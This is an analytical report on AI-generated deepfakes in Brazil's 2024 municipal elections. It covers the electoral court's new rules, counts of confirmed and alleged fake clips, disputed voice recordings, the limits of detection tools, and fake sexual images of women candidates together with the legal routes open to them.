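# AI deepfakes of candidates in Brazil's 2024 municipal elections

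## December 2023 to August 2024: the first cloned voices and the court's new rules

Brazil elects its mayors and municipal councillors on a single day every four years. In 2024 the vote was on 6 October, with run-offs for mayor on 27 October in larger cities where nobody had won a majority. *Regulating the use of AI for Brazilian elections* (2024), a briefing from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which tracks online disinformation, put the electorate at more than 150 million voters in 5,568 municipalities. These were the first Brazilian elections with specific rules on artificial intelligence, the best known of which banned deepfakes. The word usually means audio, video or images made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not, but the legal definition is narrower. Fakes of candidates still circulated, some proved and others only alleged.

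A separate branch of the judiciary runs Brazilian elections and judges the disputes that arise from them. Under the *Resolução nº 23.735, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) of the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), local electoral judges are the first to hear charges of wrongdoing in municipal races. Appeals go to the state's regional electoral court (TRE) and then to the TSE in Brasília, which makes the final ruling and also writes the rules for each election. So a complaint about a fake recording of a mayoral candidate started with a local judge, who had to apply rules the TSE had written only months before.

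### How to fake a voice or a face

A voice-cloning program starts with a model trained on many hours of speech by many people to turn text into sound. The user supplies a sample of the voice to be imitated; a minute or less can be enough. The program converts the sample into numbers that describe the voice's pitch, timbre and accent, then uses them to generate speech in that voice from any text the user types. Replacing a face takes more work. In the classic method, one neural network learns to compress pictures of an actor and the target into a shared description of pose, expression and lighting, and a second network learns to rebuild the target's face from that description. When someone feeds in footage of the actor, the second network draws the target's face with the actor's expressions, and other software blends it into each frame. Simpler tools redraw only the mouth to match a new soundtrack.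 *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024* (Leite and Azeredo, 2025), an article in the TSE's journal, cites a description of such software as affordable and intuitive to use.

Audio is the easiest of these to make, since any mayor has hours of speeches and interviews online. It is also hard to check, because a listener has no lips or shadows to inspect and people expect a leaked phone recording to sound bad, which hides the flaws of a clone. In Brazil such a clip would naturally spread on WhatsApp, where many people get their news. A forwarded voice message usually arrives with no trace of who recorded it, and fact-checkers cannot search private groups. The remaining clues are slight. The AI consultant Pedro Burgos pointed out that the voice in a later fake recording of the judge Alexandre de Moraes did not always end its sentences properly, a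 common fault of audio generators, according to O Popular's *Áudio de Moraes sobre proibir linguajar evangélico foi feito por IA*. The fact-checkers had also searched for any public record of the remarks and found none, but that kind of search helps little when the supposed remark was private.

### The clips that came before the rules

The best documented early case comes from Manaus, capital of the state of Amazonas. In the week before Christmas 2023, the mayor, David Almeida, surprised teachers by announcing that they would get no year-end bonus because of a cut in money from Fundeb, the public fund for basic education. A recording then circulated in which a voice like Almeida's insulted teachers. On Friday 22 December, Almeida took it to the Federal Police and told reporters that someone had used AI to set him against the teachers while the bonus was in dispute.

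Rede Onda Digital reported the first findings in *É uma armação para me colocar contra os professores, diz David Almeida*. Police experts judged the file to be a montage of audio already on the internet, and investigators identified two people through the WhatsApp number that had first sent it. The police later searched suspects' premises and seized equipment in Operation Nirmata, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Audio Used to Defame Manaus Mayor Triggers Federal Investigation* (2024), an entry in an incident database whose summaries are machine-written.

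The police finding establishes that the recording was fake, but is less clear about how it was made. "Montage" from online audio could mean that the makers fed Almeida's speeches into a voice model, or that they cut and pasted pieces of existing recordings. The claim that AI produced the clip comes from Almeida and the OECD entry. It is plausible, but the reported forensic result alone does not establish it. Many of the 2024 cases involve the same uncertainty.

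Similar clips appeared outside Manaus. DFRLab counted at least three fake audio clips of likely mayoral candidates before the end of February 2024, all spread in WhatsApp groups. In each, the candidate seemed to be criticising or insulting public servants or political opponents. Insulting public servants could plausibly hurt a mayoral candidate, because a mayor employs the city's teachers, who vote, as do their families, and listeners might believe a politician would say such things in private. DFRLab's *Brazil’s electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* (2024) later identified six confirmed or alleged cases from December 2023 to April 2024. The two periods overlap, so the figures should not be added together. The clips were few, but they mattered because they appeared while the TSE was revising its campaign rules.

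### What the February 2024 resolution prohibits

The TSE approved Resolution 23.732, proposed by Justice Cármen Lúcia, on 27 February 2024. It amends Resolution 23.610, the general campaign rules of 2019. Most of the AI provisions are in a series of new articles beginning at 9-B (TSE, *Resolução nº 23.732*, 2024).

Article 9-B requires anyone responsible for campaign material that uses AI-generated images or sound to state, explicitly and prominently, that the content is fabricated or manipulated, and to name the technology. Audio carries this notice at the start, a still image carries it as a watermark and in the audio description, and a video needs both forms. Printed material needs it on every page where the content appears. No label is needed for adjustments that improve picture or sound quality, graphic elements such as logos, or customary campaign devices, such as a composite photograph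 in which a candidate and a supporter seem to stand side by side. DFRLab described these exemptions as the only situations in which campaigns may use AI at all, which is too strict a reading.

Chatbots and avatars need the label too, and may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. If the label is missing, the platform must take the material down at once, on its own initiative or on a judge's order.

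Article 9-C contains the prohibitions. Its opening paragraph (the *caput*) forbids fabricated or manipulated content that spreads "notoriously untrue" or decontextualised facts and could damage the balance of the contest or the integrity of the electoral process. The ban applies whether or not the content was made with AI, so it also covers a crude splice.

Paragraph 1, the deepfake ban, forbids using synthetic audio, video or a combination of both to harm or favour a candidacy by creating, replacing or altering the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person, even with that person's consent. The ban therefore applies to a party that uses a deepfake of a dead leader to endorse its candidate, as well as to a rival who fakes an insult. On the plain wording, it also applies to candidates who clone their own voices to record more messages than they have time for.

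Under paragraph 2, a breach of either prohibition counts as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, and leads to loss of the candidate's registration or, after the election, of the office. Such charges are usually brought in an abuse-of-power case, known by its Portuguese initials AIJE. The paragraph sets no threshold of seriousness, so the same rule covers one trivial clip and a months-long operation. It also cites an Electoral Code provision that makes it a crime to produce, offer or sell video with false content about parties or candidates.

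Judges can also impose a much milder penalty. Article 9-H lets them add to a removal order the fine in Article 57-D of the Elections Law, which runs from R$5,000 to R$30,000 (roughly US$1,000 to US$6,000 at the time). Article 9-H covers breaches of 9-C and of an older rule on false information, but not of 9-B, so a missing label on its own leads to removal and, at most, an inquiry into abuse.

The heaviest new duties fell on platforms. Article 9-D requires them to take measures against false content that could affect the integrity of the election, and to act on users' reports without waiting for a judge. Article 9-E makes them jointly liable, under civil and administrative law, if they fail to remove certain material immediately during the electoral period. The list includes attacks on democratic institutions, false claims about the voting process, threats against electoral staff, hate speech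 and, as its last item, manipulated content that breaks the labelling rules. That item doesn't cover a properly labelled deepfake, although the deepfake is still illegal under Article 9-C.

### Problems in the drafting

The most consequential problem is that two parts of Article 9-C set different tests. The *caput* requires that the content have the potential to do harm, while paragraph 1 requires only that the synthetic clip serve to harm or favour a candidacy. Courts later split over whether paragraph 1 is a freestanding ban or a special case of the *caput*. Under the first reading, a clumsy joke video with a cloned voice is illegal, while under the second, a judge must first ask whether the joke could have hurt anybody's chances.

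The TSE's *Análise de Contribuições* (2024) sets the draft that the court put to public hearing beside the comments it received and the rapporteur's verdict on each. The draft already had the test of potential harm, but it did not have the flat ban. The ban came from a comment proposing to forbid tools that synthesise human images or sounds "in video and audio", which the rapporteur marked "accept". The rapporteur rejected a proposal to allow deepfakes in campaign material as long as they carried a prominent warning. So the court seems to have attached an absolute prohibition to a conditional one without adjusting either. This history favours the stricter reading, because a ban added on purpose should have some effect of its own, but it does not compel that reading.

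The same comment probably explains the second difficulty. Paragraph 1 covers audio and video but not still images, although the resolution's definition of synthetic content includes them, along with text. (The "image" of a person that the paragraph protects is the person's likeness, so the word does not add still images to the list.) A fake photograph needs a label under 9-B, and it is illegal under the *caput* if it spreads a falsehood that could do damage. Another new provision, in Article 10, expressly forbids fabricated images that spread false facts about candidates. But the automatic ban does not apply to still images, which make up most fake nudes of candidates.

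Articles 9-B and 9-C also conflict to some extent. 9-B allows avatars with a label, but 9-C forbids synthetic video of even a fictitious person if it favours a candidacy, and a campaign is unlikely to pay for an avatar that doesn't. Leite and Azeredo add that the definition of synthetic content depends on the words "significantly modified", which the resolution never explains.

The rules also left a gap in consistency between courts. Article 9-F requires local judges to follow the TSE's collegiate decisions when the same false content, or a lightly edited copy, reappears, and Article 9-G creates a public repository where they can look up those decisions. But 9-F covers only falsehoods about the voting system, the electoral process and the electoral courts. Each judge therefore ruled independently on fake clips of candidates until a higher court heard an appeal.

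### Did the rules bind only campaigns?

The wording of the court's rules does not limit them to campaigns, although DFRLab thought they focused on campaign-made media and had no policy for content from people with no link to a party or candidate. Article 9-C forbids a use, "whatever its form or modality", without specifying who the user is. Article 3-C, which extends the AI rules to the months before the official campaign opened on 16 August, refers to the people and entities responsible for creating and spreading the content and does not mention candidates. Platforms must remove unlabelled fakes regardless of who posted them.

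DFRLab's worry is more convincing when applied to punishment. Ordinary voters have no candidate registration or office to lose, so they realistically risked only a removal order and a fine, and even those required someone to find out who had made the clip. Two years later, it was still unsettled how far the prohibitions may limit what private individuals post. Artigo 19 (2026), a free-expression organisation, listed this question among the problems with the next set of rules.

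### The argument over the court's role

Congress had still passed no general law on AI or social media when the campaign was about to start (Itabira Online, 2024). Bill 2630, on platforms, was pending, and the platform companies had worked to defeat it. The TSE therefore relied on powers it already had under two articles of the Elections Law, which the resolution's preamble cites. Article 57-J requires the court to regulate online campaigning in line with current technology. Article 105 lets it issue instructions for each election, provided they neither restrict rights nor create penalties beyond those in the law.

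Moraes, then president of the TSE, presented the rules as a deterrent, warning that candidates who used AI to attack opponents could be disqualified or lose their mandates, according to JURIST's *Brazil electoral authority warns against employing artificial intelligence in electoral campaigning*. Cármen Lúcia argued more broadly that the court had to understand how new technologies influence voters, and said technology would not be used to undermine democracy or voters' freedom.

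The court's power to do this by resolution is open to question, and Santos examines its legality in a study from Rio de Janeiro's school for judges. The main issue is the condition in Article 105. In the court's favour, loss of registration for abuse of power and the fine in Article 57-D both existed before 2024, so the resolution created no new type of penalty. The court's case is weaker where the resolution declares in advance that every deepfake is an abuse, because that judgement would otherwise depend on the facts of the case.

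*Protegendo o oásis enquanto aprendemos a usá-lo*, a technical note on the resolution from the think tank Instituto Sivis, also objected that identifying disinformation is subjective and that the drafting had lacked public debate. The second objection is only partly right. The court held a hearing, answered the comments one by one, and changed the text in response to some of them. But the public never saw the flat ban in draft, and another round of comments might have caught its gaps.

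Platforms objected most loudly to the resolution. Brazil's 2014 internet law had generally made them liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order, and the resolution reversed this rule for election periods. Google and Meta asked the TSE to change the text so that they would not be liable for content users produced, but the court refused. Its table of comments shows that it also rejected proposals to make removal wait for a court order and accepted one to take content down first and investigate afterwards.

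Leite and Azeredo generally think the resolution gave judges a useful legal basis, but they also make the best case against immediate removal. In their example, someone posts a genuine old video in which a candidate contradicts his present position. The candidate reports it as an unlabelled deepfake, and the company, fearing a penalty, deletes it without hearing from the person who posted it. Voters lose a true piece of information. Leite and Azeredo propose giving the user 12 or 24 hours to respond, except in flagrant cases such as incitement to violence. That would help in their example, but it would have done little in a case like Manaus, where the clip moved through private groups. They concede that the effects of such material are almost irreversible once it has spread.

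The companies' first visible response concerned advertising. The resolution also required platforms that sold political ads to have a searchable, real-time archive of them in place by early May. Google announced that month that it would stop carrying election ads in Brazil because of technical difficulties with the archive and a definition of political content it considered too broad. X stopped selling political ads there at about the same time, without explaining why.

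## May to October 2024: the fakes that circulated and how much they mattered

DFRLab researcher Beatriz Farrugia produced the most detailed count of deepfakes in the 2024 campaign. She recorded 78 confirmed or alleged cases in 67 cities between 1 May and the run-offs on 27 October. DFRLab does not separate confirmed cases from alleged ones, and its method depended on someone having complained, so the total may include material that was not a deepfake and omit deepfakes that drew no complaint.

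### How DFRLab found its cases

No reliable tool could scan social media for synthetic content, and people who make deceptive fakes do not label them. DFRLab therefore looked for people talking about fakes, which in practice meant it could count a fake only if somebody had publicly called it one. It searched for "deepfake" and "artificial intelligence" in Portuguese on news sites, blogs and X, in posts and political ads on Facebook and Instagram, and in 290 public WhatsApp groups about politics. It also followed 815 official profiles of candidates and would-be candidates for mayor of the state capitals.

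Of the 78 cases, 65 concerned candidates for mayor, nine for council and four for deputy mayor. There were 48 videos, 17 audio clips and six still images, and DFRLab could not establish the format of the other seven. WhatsApp was the main channel in 25 cases, Instagram in 13, and TikTok, X and YouTube in a combined six. The authorities had received reports of 49 cases.

| What the fake did | Cases |
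|---|---|
| Accused a candidate of a crime or misconduct | 27 |
| Imitated a journalist or a news report | 10 |
| Misled voters about the ballot, a rally or another political event | 8 |
| Made a joke | 8 |
| Put a woman candidate in a sexual image | 5 |
| Borrowed the face or voice of President Lula or former president Bolsonaro | 4 |
| Ran a scam | 1 |
| Unknown, because DFRLab could not obtain the material | 15 |

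São Paulo had eight cases. The other 66 cities shared 70, so at least 62 of them had exactly one. The fakes could have been isolated stunts, or a local newspaper or lawsuit could have exposed one clip per town while nobody counted the rest.

An earlier trial by DFRLab and NetLab, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, gives some reason to suspect undercounting (*Lessons from the pre-campaign*, 2024). Between June and August, they monitored 1,588 public WhatsApp groups and channels with about 48,000 users, and 854 Telegram groups with about 76,000. They found no electoral deepfakes. In the same months, news alerts turned up 16 cases in the press, most of which had reportedly circulated in WhatsApp groups. Either those fakes moved through other groups, or people forwarded them without typing the words the researchers were looking for. This kind of search would also miss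 any fake so convincing that nobody called it fake.

Candidates' own posts yielded even less. The word "deepfake" appeared once in 58,271 posts, in a video that Kim Kataguiri, then hoping to run for mayor of São Paulo, had labelled a deepfake himself. It showed Lula fleeing from a group of men. Another 45 posts mentioned artificial intelligence, mostly in news about the technology or plans to use it in city administration. Because the 815 profiles covered only state capitals, DFRLab could generally find a fake in a small town only if it had reached the press, a court or a public conversation online.

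The search also picks up things that are not deepfakes. In Gravataí, in the far south, two candidates complained of a "deepfake" that put their heads on clowns' bodies. One judge accepted the description, but another later called the picture a crude montage. DFRLab found this confusion among candidates, judges and other authorities. A politician who falsely calls a genuine recording a deepfake can also create a "case". The true number of deepfakes could therefore be higher or lower than 78.

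### Attacks on candidates

Accusations of crime or misconduct often took the form of a leak. In Ribeirão Pires, in the state of São Paulo, a video on WhatsApp featured a voice that sounded like the mayoral candidate Gabriel Roncon and seemed to admit tampering with the results of an electoral poll. Roncon reported that the voice was AI-generated. DFRLab describes no forensic test, so the case is best treated as alleged. The count of 17 audio clips probably understates the role of cloned voices, because it leaves out videos like this one, where the allegedly fake part was the sound.

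Márcio Viana, the mayor of Vitória do Xingu in the Amazonian state of Pará, reported a video of a man being intimate with a teenager, with text that identified the man as Viana. He called it a deepfake, but a false caption on a video of somebody else would do the same damage without AI.

Faked television news reports were more credible than anonymous voice messages. On 6 August a video appeared in Igarapé do Meio, in Maranhão, that used footage from *Fantástico*, a programme on the TV Globo network, to accuse the town's government of fraud in public education. The footage was genuine, but the original report, from January, was about three other towns in the state. The mayor's wife was running for mayor of another town, Santa Inês, which may explain the attack, according to DFRLab and NetLab UFRJ. In Fortaleza, the capital of Ceará, somebody altered footage from the programme *Domingo Espetacular*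 to link local politicians to the Primeiro Comando da Capital, Brazil's largest criminal organisation. The case involved Evandro Leitão, the mayoral candidate of Lula's Workers' Party. DFRLab treats the link as false but calls the video only an alleged deepfake.

Other fakes invented endorsements. In August, a fake TikTok video showed Bolsonaro asking his supporters to vote for Pablo Marçal in São Paulo. Marçal had sought his endorsement, but Bolsonaro was backing a rival, Ricardo Nunes. The clip had the watermark of an account that used Bolsonaro's name but was not his. In Mirassol, in São Paulo state, a fake Lula voice invited "leftists" to a convention while the screen showed two candidates from a party other than Lula's, presumably to lose them conservative votes.

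A few fakes concerned the voting itself. In Monsenhor Gil, in Piauí, an Instagram account posted a video in which the mayoral candidate Evandro Abreu seemed to give voters misleading instructions for filling out their ballots. This is more serious than a false insult, because a voter who believes it could waste their vote without changing their mind about any candidate.

On 25 September a user of a public WhatsApp group posted an altered debate video in which Marçal appeared to apologise to another São Paulo candidate, Tabata Amaral, and hug her. DFRLab classified it as misleading content about political events. *AI in the 2024 Brazilian elections* (2024), by the digital-rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil and the research group Aláfia Lab, lists it among fakes that voters made to spread disinformation. But the video ended with red hearts and the words "Love you", so it may well have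 been a joke.

### Fakes that candidates made for themselves

Some of the 78 cases promoted a candidate instead of attacking one. Ricardo Lages, a mayoral candidate in Itapecuru Mirim, in Maranhão, posted a video in which William Bonner, then the anchor of Brazil's most-watched news programme, appeared to promise great news from Lages's campaign. In João Pessoa, Eliza Virginia shared one in which Bonner appeared to call her the best candidate for the council. Both fakes exploited viewers' trust in Bonner, so they could deceive voters as effectively as an attack.

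Bruno Reis, the mayor of Salvador, posted two videos that put his face on the body of a man dancing to his campaign jingle. They probably deceived no one. Data Privacy Brasil noted that the Instagram versions carried an AI label but the TikTok versions did not. A council candidate in Minas Gerais put his face on a girl in a popular meme. Thiago Silva, a mayoral candidate in Rondonópolis, Mato Grosso, accused opponents of using the same meme against him.

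Leitão, the target of the fake crime report in Fortaleza, also posted a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift and other celebrities seemed to endorse him. The TSE upheld a fine for the video in *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026).

Most campaign use of AI was more routine. Candidates' ads on Meta's platforms used AI mainly for campaign songs, and council candidates with small budgets benefited most. Amaral's campaign had a chatbot called Rita to answer voters' questions on WhatsApp. Neither the songs nor the chatbot were deepfakes in the ordinary sense.

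### The recordings nobody could settle

If voters know that AI can copy a voice, a politician can gain an advantage by calling a possibly genuine recording fake. This advantage is called the "liar's dividend," and two disputes in 2024 seemed to offer politicians a chance to gain it.

One case arose in the Fortaleza run-off between Leitão and André Fernandes, a federal deputy allied with Bolsonaro. In a recording on WhatsApp, a voice like Fernandes's said he was worried that his opponent had overtaken him and talked of giving large amounts of money to pastors and community leaders. Fernandes called it a deepfake, accused Leitão of creating it and said he had gone to the Federal Police. He had produced no evidence by the time DFRLab published its study in late November.

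Projeto Comprova, a Brazilian fact-checking project, gave the audio to experts and ran it through detection software. One expert found irregular rhythm and intonation, among other signs that the voice might have been generated, edited or imitated. Another concluded that the voice was Fernandes's. The detection programs also disagreed. According to CIMPLE Explorer, a database of fact-checks, the fact-checkers at Aos Fatos rejected a claim by Fernandes's supporters on 27 October, the day of the vote. The supporters had said he had proved both that AI made the recording and that Leitão's campaign had spread it. The verdict did not establish whether the audio was genuine.

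The disagreement is not surprising, because a detector learns from examples of real and synthetic speech to look for statistical traces that voice generators leave behind. It can fail when a clip comes from a generator missing from those examples, or when the language or recording conditions differ. Portuguese had no public dataset for this purpose until 2025. *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (Gris, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested current detectors and found that they still generalise badly to Brazilian political speech. The type of generator and the amount of manipulation affected the results more than the speaker's demographic group did. WhatsApp also compresses audio, which can remove some of the traces. The organisation WITNESS, which used a network of about 40 experts to examine suspicious clips, had already encountered the problem elsewhere. Its project manager, Shirin Anlen,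 told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that her field was less prepared for audio than for video.

The other dispute came from Palmas, capital of Tocantins. On 23 September the mayoral candidate Júnior Geo broadcast on television a recording in which a voice attributed to his opponent Janad Valcari aggressively called an employee an idiot. The recording also circulated widely on WhatsApp. Valcari said it was a deepfake, and an investigation was still open in November. Investigators could ask Geo where the recording came from, whereas in the Fortaleza case they first had to find whoever had put the recording on WhatsApp.

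No later public finding appears to have settled either dispute, so both are weak tests of the liar's dividend, which requires a genuine recording and a denial that worked. Uncertainty like this hurts honest candidates as well as helping dishonest ones. In Fortaleza, voters could not tell whether Fernandes was unable to clear his name over a fake or was benefiting from doubt about a real recording in the last days of a close race.

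Six candidates paid for ads on Meta's platforms to tell voters that a deepfake had targeted them. Such an ad may reassure people who have heard the fake, but even when the candidate is a real victim, it also introduces the accusation to others.

### Fewer than feared, or harder to see?

The 67 cities in DFRLab's count are 1.2% of Brazil's 5,568 municipalities, but they include several of the largest. São Paulo alone has about 6% of the country's voters. Well over 1.2% of Brazilians therefore lived in a city where someone had reported a fake, although most of them may never have seen it.

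Data Privacy Brasil monitored platforms, the press and fact-checkers from 16 August to 31 October and concluded that the expected mass use of AI "did not happen". It found isolated cases, most with little repercussion, and judged that most false news did not involve AI. It considered the most damaging fake of the first round to be a manipulated image that involved little AI. It does not name the case, but the description fits the forged medical report that Marçal posted two days before the vote to accuse a rival, Guilherme Boulos, of using cocaine.

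DFRLab's 78 alleged deepfakes also look few beside the number of lawsuits over disinformation. In *A desinformação e os desafios para a democracia*, Pimenta (2023) used the TSE's open data to count 7,848 suits in 2024 over the spread of knowingly false news, 772 of them in Ceará. The paper's journal issue is dated before the election. The ratio between the two figures would mean little, because a single incident can produce several suits and some deepfake complaints fall under other headings. Ingrid Borges de Azevedo's dissertation at the University of Brasília analysed 101 regional court rulings on deepfakes from the same elections. That is more than DFRLab's count, but it is a count of judgments, some of which may have found no deepfake.

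Election observers found even fewer cases. *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras* (Santano, 2025) reports that the observer mission of Transparência Eleitoral Brasil monitored 975 TikTok accounts from 4 September to 28 October, searched the platform for relevant terms and tested videos with a free detection tool. The final sample had 20 items of suspected AI content. The mission had expected little AI disinformation and more humour, but TikTok was a poor place to test this, because DFRLab traced only three of its cases there and 25 to WhatsApp. The observers had little choice of platform, because Meta had announced that in August it would close CrowdTangle, the tool researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

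DFRLab and NetLab UFRJ warn that their figures may be too low. Their failure to find fakes in more than 1,500 WhatsApp groups and channels supports the warning, and some cases in small towns with no local press must have gone unreported. But candidates had lawyers and strong reasons to complain about a damaging fake. There were probably more than 78 cases, perhaps several times more, but that does not make it likely that deepfakes were widespread and went unnoticed.

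There is much less evidence on how many people saw the fakes. WhatsApp publishes no audience figures for forwarded clips, and Data Privacy Brasil gives no view counts to support its judgement that the fakes had low repercussion. National totals can also mislead in a municipal election, because a few hundred listeners, negligible in São Paulo, could be a sizeable part of the electorate in a small town.

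The relative calm of 2024 does not seem to have lasted into the 2026 general election. Agência Lupa, a fact-checking organisation, analysed 920 pieces of AI content and identified 554 deepfakes (Jornal de Brasília, *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa*, 2026). The analysis covered 40 days, and 371 items carried an AI label (Meio News, *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição*, 2026). False endorsements reached millions of views (Verificado, *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil*, 2026). The 2026 race was national and the method was different, so the figures cannot safely be compared directly with 2024, but nothing in the 2024 record reached an audience close to that size.

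### Did any votes change?

No published survey or analysis of results appears to have measured whether a deepfake changed votes in any 2024 race. The academic claims are broader than their evidence. Jacome and Holanda, in *Estratégias de combate ao deepfake nas eleições municipais de 2024*, argue from a literature review and case studies that deepfakes amplify false news and so affect public opinion. Case studies can establish that fakes circulated, but not how people would have voted without them. Gizmodo's *Deepfakes Barely Impacted 2024 Elections Because They Aren’t Very Good, Research Finds* (2024) summarises research on elections around the world that found no material effect, partly because people recognise AI images. That explanation is more convincing for a deepfake of a dancing mayor than for a voice recording on which experts cannot agree.

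It is hard to tell from the election results how much the fakes mattered. In July the mayor of Macapá, Dr. Furlan, warned his followers about recordings that imitated his voice, and in October he won re-election with about 85% of the vote. David Almeida, the target of the Manaus recording about teachers, also won a second term. The fakes did not defeat either of them, but they may have lost them some votes. Valcari led the first round in Palmas and lost the run-off, which could have happened with or without the recording.

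Fortaleza is the one disputed case in which even a tiny effect could have decided the election. Fernandes led Leitão by 40.2% to 34.33% in the first round, according to Congresso em Foco's *André Fernandes e Evandro Leitão disputam segundo turno em Fortaleza*. The polling firm Quaest's first run-off survey had them level at 43%. Its next, published on 23 October and reported in Congresso em Foco's *André Fernandes e Evandro Leitão*, had Leitão ahead by 44% to 42%, with a margin of error of three points. Excluding undecided voters and those who planned to cast no valid vote, his lead was about 51% to 49%. Leitão won by roughly 50.4% to 49.6%.

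The polls show no sudden collapse for either man. Fernandes's first-round lead could have disappeared simply because supporters of the eliminated candidates, who had won about a quarter of the vote, preferred Leitão. But Leitão's final margin was about 11,000 votes, so Fernandes would have won if about four voters in every thousand had switched to him. A survey of 900 people cannot detect a shift that small, whether the recording, Fernandes's denial or something else caused it.

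## The 2024 campaign: fake sexual images of women candidates

Five of the 78 cases in DFRLab's count were fake sexual images of women running for office. The targets were Tabata Amaral and Marina Helena, candidates for mayor of São Paulo; Loreny Caetano, a candidate for mayor of Taubaté; Suéllen Rosim, who was seeking a second term as mayor of Bauru; and Letícia Arsenio, a candidate for Rio de Janeiro's city council. They belonged to five different parties.

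Such images are easy to make. A "nudifying" program finds the clothing in an ordinary photograph and uses an image generator to replace it with an invented body that fits the pose and lighting. A cruder method puts the woman's face on a picture of somebody else. Candidates publish many portraits of themselves that can be used in these ways. The practice is much more common outside politics. *Construindo Consensos* (Caballero, Ammon et al., 2024), a technical note from the Brasília law school IDP, cites a figure of more than 100,000 cases in 2023, with women as 99% of the victims.

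### The five cases

On 7 September an X account posted two images of Amaral in suggestive poses, one showing her in a swimsuit. When DFRLab checked, the post had 2,200 likes, 114 comments, 138 shares and 612 bookmarks. The Supreme Court had blocked X in Brazil about a week earlier because the company had defied its orders, and the block lasted until 8 October, two days after the first round. During the campaign, Brazilians could therefore see the post only by getting around the block, for which the court had threatened a heavy daily fine. DFRLab does not date its figures, so some of the likes may have come after the block ended. Either way, the figures are small for a city with more than nine million voters. But over four times as many users bookmarked the post as shared it, and because bookmarks are private, nobody can trace what those users did with the images afterwards.

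On 24 September, fact-checkers at Agência Lupa reported that fake nudes of Amaral and Helena were circulating on WhatsApp, Telegram and a pornographic site, as well as on X. Lupa found that the makers had used genuine photographs of the two women, according to Congresso em Foco.

*'Fakenudes'* (Silva, 2024) reported that Amaral filed a criminal complaint with the Electoral Court. The OECD's *Tabata Amaral Takes Legal Action Against AI-Generated Deepfake Scandal* (2024) calls it a complaint of electoral defamation, and her lawyers wanted the authorities to identify those responsible. The case was still under investigation at the end of September. In June 2026, Correio Braziliense's *PL da deepfake contra mulher pode ser votado* (2026) still cited it as an example of AI-made humiliation, without mentioning an arrest or a conviction.

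Less is known about what Helena did. O Globo's list of sexual deepfakes under investigation on 30 September, which Caballero and colleagues quote, includes complaints by Amaral, Rosim and Arsenio but none by Helena.

In Bauru, somebody put Rosim's face on the body of a naked woman and circulated the picture on WhatsApp. Rosim went to the police in September, and officers ran the picture through an online detector called "AI or Not?", which classified it as AI-generated, according to Correio da Manhã's *Interior soma mais de 30 vítimas de deepfake nos últimos dois anos* (2026). One detector's result is weak evidence that AI made the picture, although a manual montage would have wronged her just as much. The police report also noted WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label, which the newspaper took as a sign of wide circulation. WhatsApp adds that label once a message has passed through a chain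 of at least five forwards, which does not establish how many people saw the picture.

Sixteen months later, Correio da Manhã named no suspect in Rosim's case. It reported suspects in three other fake-nude cases in the region, all in schools, where the victims and the people who made the images knew each other. Anyone can find photos of a candidate, so the police have many more possible suspects in a case like Rosim's.

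Arsenio found 21 photographs and a video with her face on a pornographic site, alongside her campaign number, according to the television programme *Fantástico*. She filed a police report, and that investigation was also open at the end of September. Caetano's case is the least documented. Azevedo (2025), in *Deepfakes contra candidatas nas eleições*, cites press reports that sexual images of Caetano circulated during the campaign, but does not identify a platform or mention a complaint or outcome. For both women, the public evidence that AI made the images comes from press accounts, not a published forensic test.

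### The legal routes

Amaral publicly cited Law 14.192 of 2021, on gender-based political violence. The law covers any act or omission meant to prevent, hinder or restrict a woman's political rights, and it added Article 326-B to the Electoral Code. That article, as quoted in the case files of the MPF, the federal prosecution service, makes it a crime to harass, humiliate, persecute or threaten a woman candidate or officeholder by any means. The offender must act with contempt for her as a woman, or for her colour, race or ethnicity, and must intend to hinder her campaign or her work in office. The penalty is one to four years in prison. A fake nude of a candidate easily counts as humiliation. Intent is harder to prove, because someone who forwards the picture can say it was a joke or that he had no interest in the election.

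Another crime, political violence under Article 359-P of the Penal Code, carries three to six years in prison. It applies when someone uses physical, sexual or psychological violence to restrict a person's political rights because of sex, race, religion or origin. MPF prosecutors say it belongs in the ordinary federal courts, not the electoral courts. This division was confusing enough that in 2024 the coordinator of the prosecution service's working group on the subject asked for formal guidance on who should prosecute which crime, according to the MPF (2024).

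A victim could also rely on Article 216-B of the Penal Code, which since 2018 has made it a crime to edit a person into a nude or sexual scene. Prosecutors do not have to prove an electoral motive, but the maximum sentence is one year.

Article 21 of the Marco Civil, Brazil's internet law, applies to platforms, so unlike all these crimes it does not require a culprit. The law usually required a court order before a platform could be liable, but Article 21 made an exception for nudity and private sexual acts. If the victim or her lawyer gave notice and the platform failed to remove the material diligently, it could be liable for the violation of her privacy. The drafters were thinking of genuine leaks. The article refers to material published without the authorisation of its "participants", and a woman in a fake nude did not participate in making it. Judges could reasonably read the article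 to include her, since the injury is much the same, but Amaral's swimsuit picture might not count as nudity.

The electoral rules also had a gap, because the automatic ban on deepfakes in the TSE's February 2024 resolution does not cover still pictures. Caballero and colleagues think platforms could have removed fake nudes quickly under the rule on unlabelled content, which obliges them to act without a court order, and that the TSE should have issued guidance on using it. This is sensible, but labelling only addresses deception. Costa and Carvalho (2026) classify sexual deepfakes as image-based sexual abuse, a category that also includes leaked private photographs. On that view, the wrong is sexualising a woman without her consent, which a "made with AI" watermark would not repair.

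### New laws since 2024

Congress first increased the penalty for an existing crime, psychological violence against women. Law 15.123, of April 2025, raises the basic sentence of six months to two years by half when the offender uses AI or other technology to alter the victim's image or voice. Brazilian criminal law does not apply harsher penalties retroactively, so the increase cannot affect anyone who made the 2024 images.

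A separate bill, 5.695/23, would set two to four years in prison for using AI-altered photos, video or sound as a form of violence against women. Correio Braziliense's *Deepfakes entram no Código Penal* (2026) reported that the Chamber of Deputies took up the bill under an urgency procedure around the start of July 2026. A vote in the Chamber alone would not add the crime to the Penal Code, despite the article's headline ("Deepfakes enter the Penal Code").

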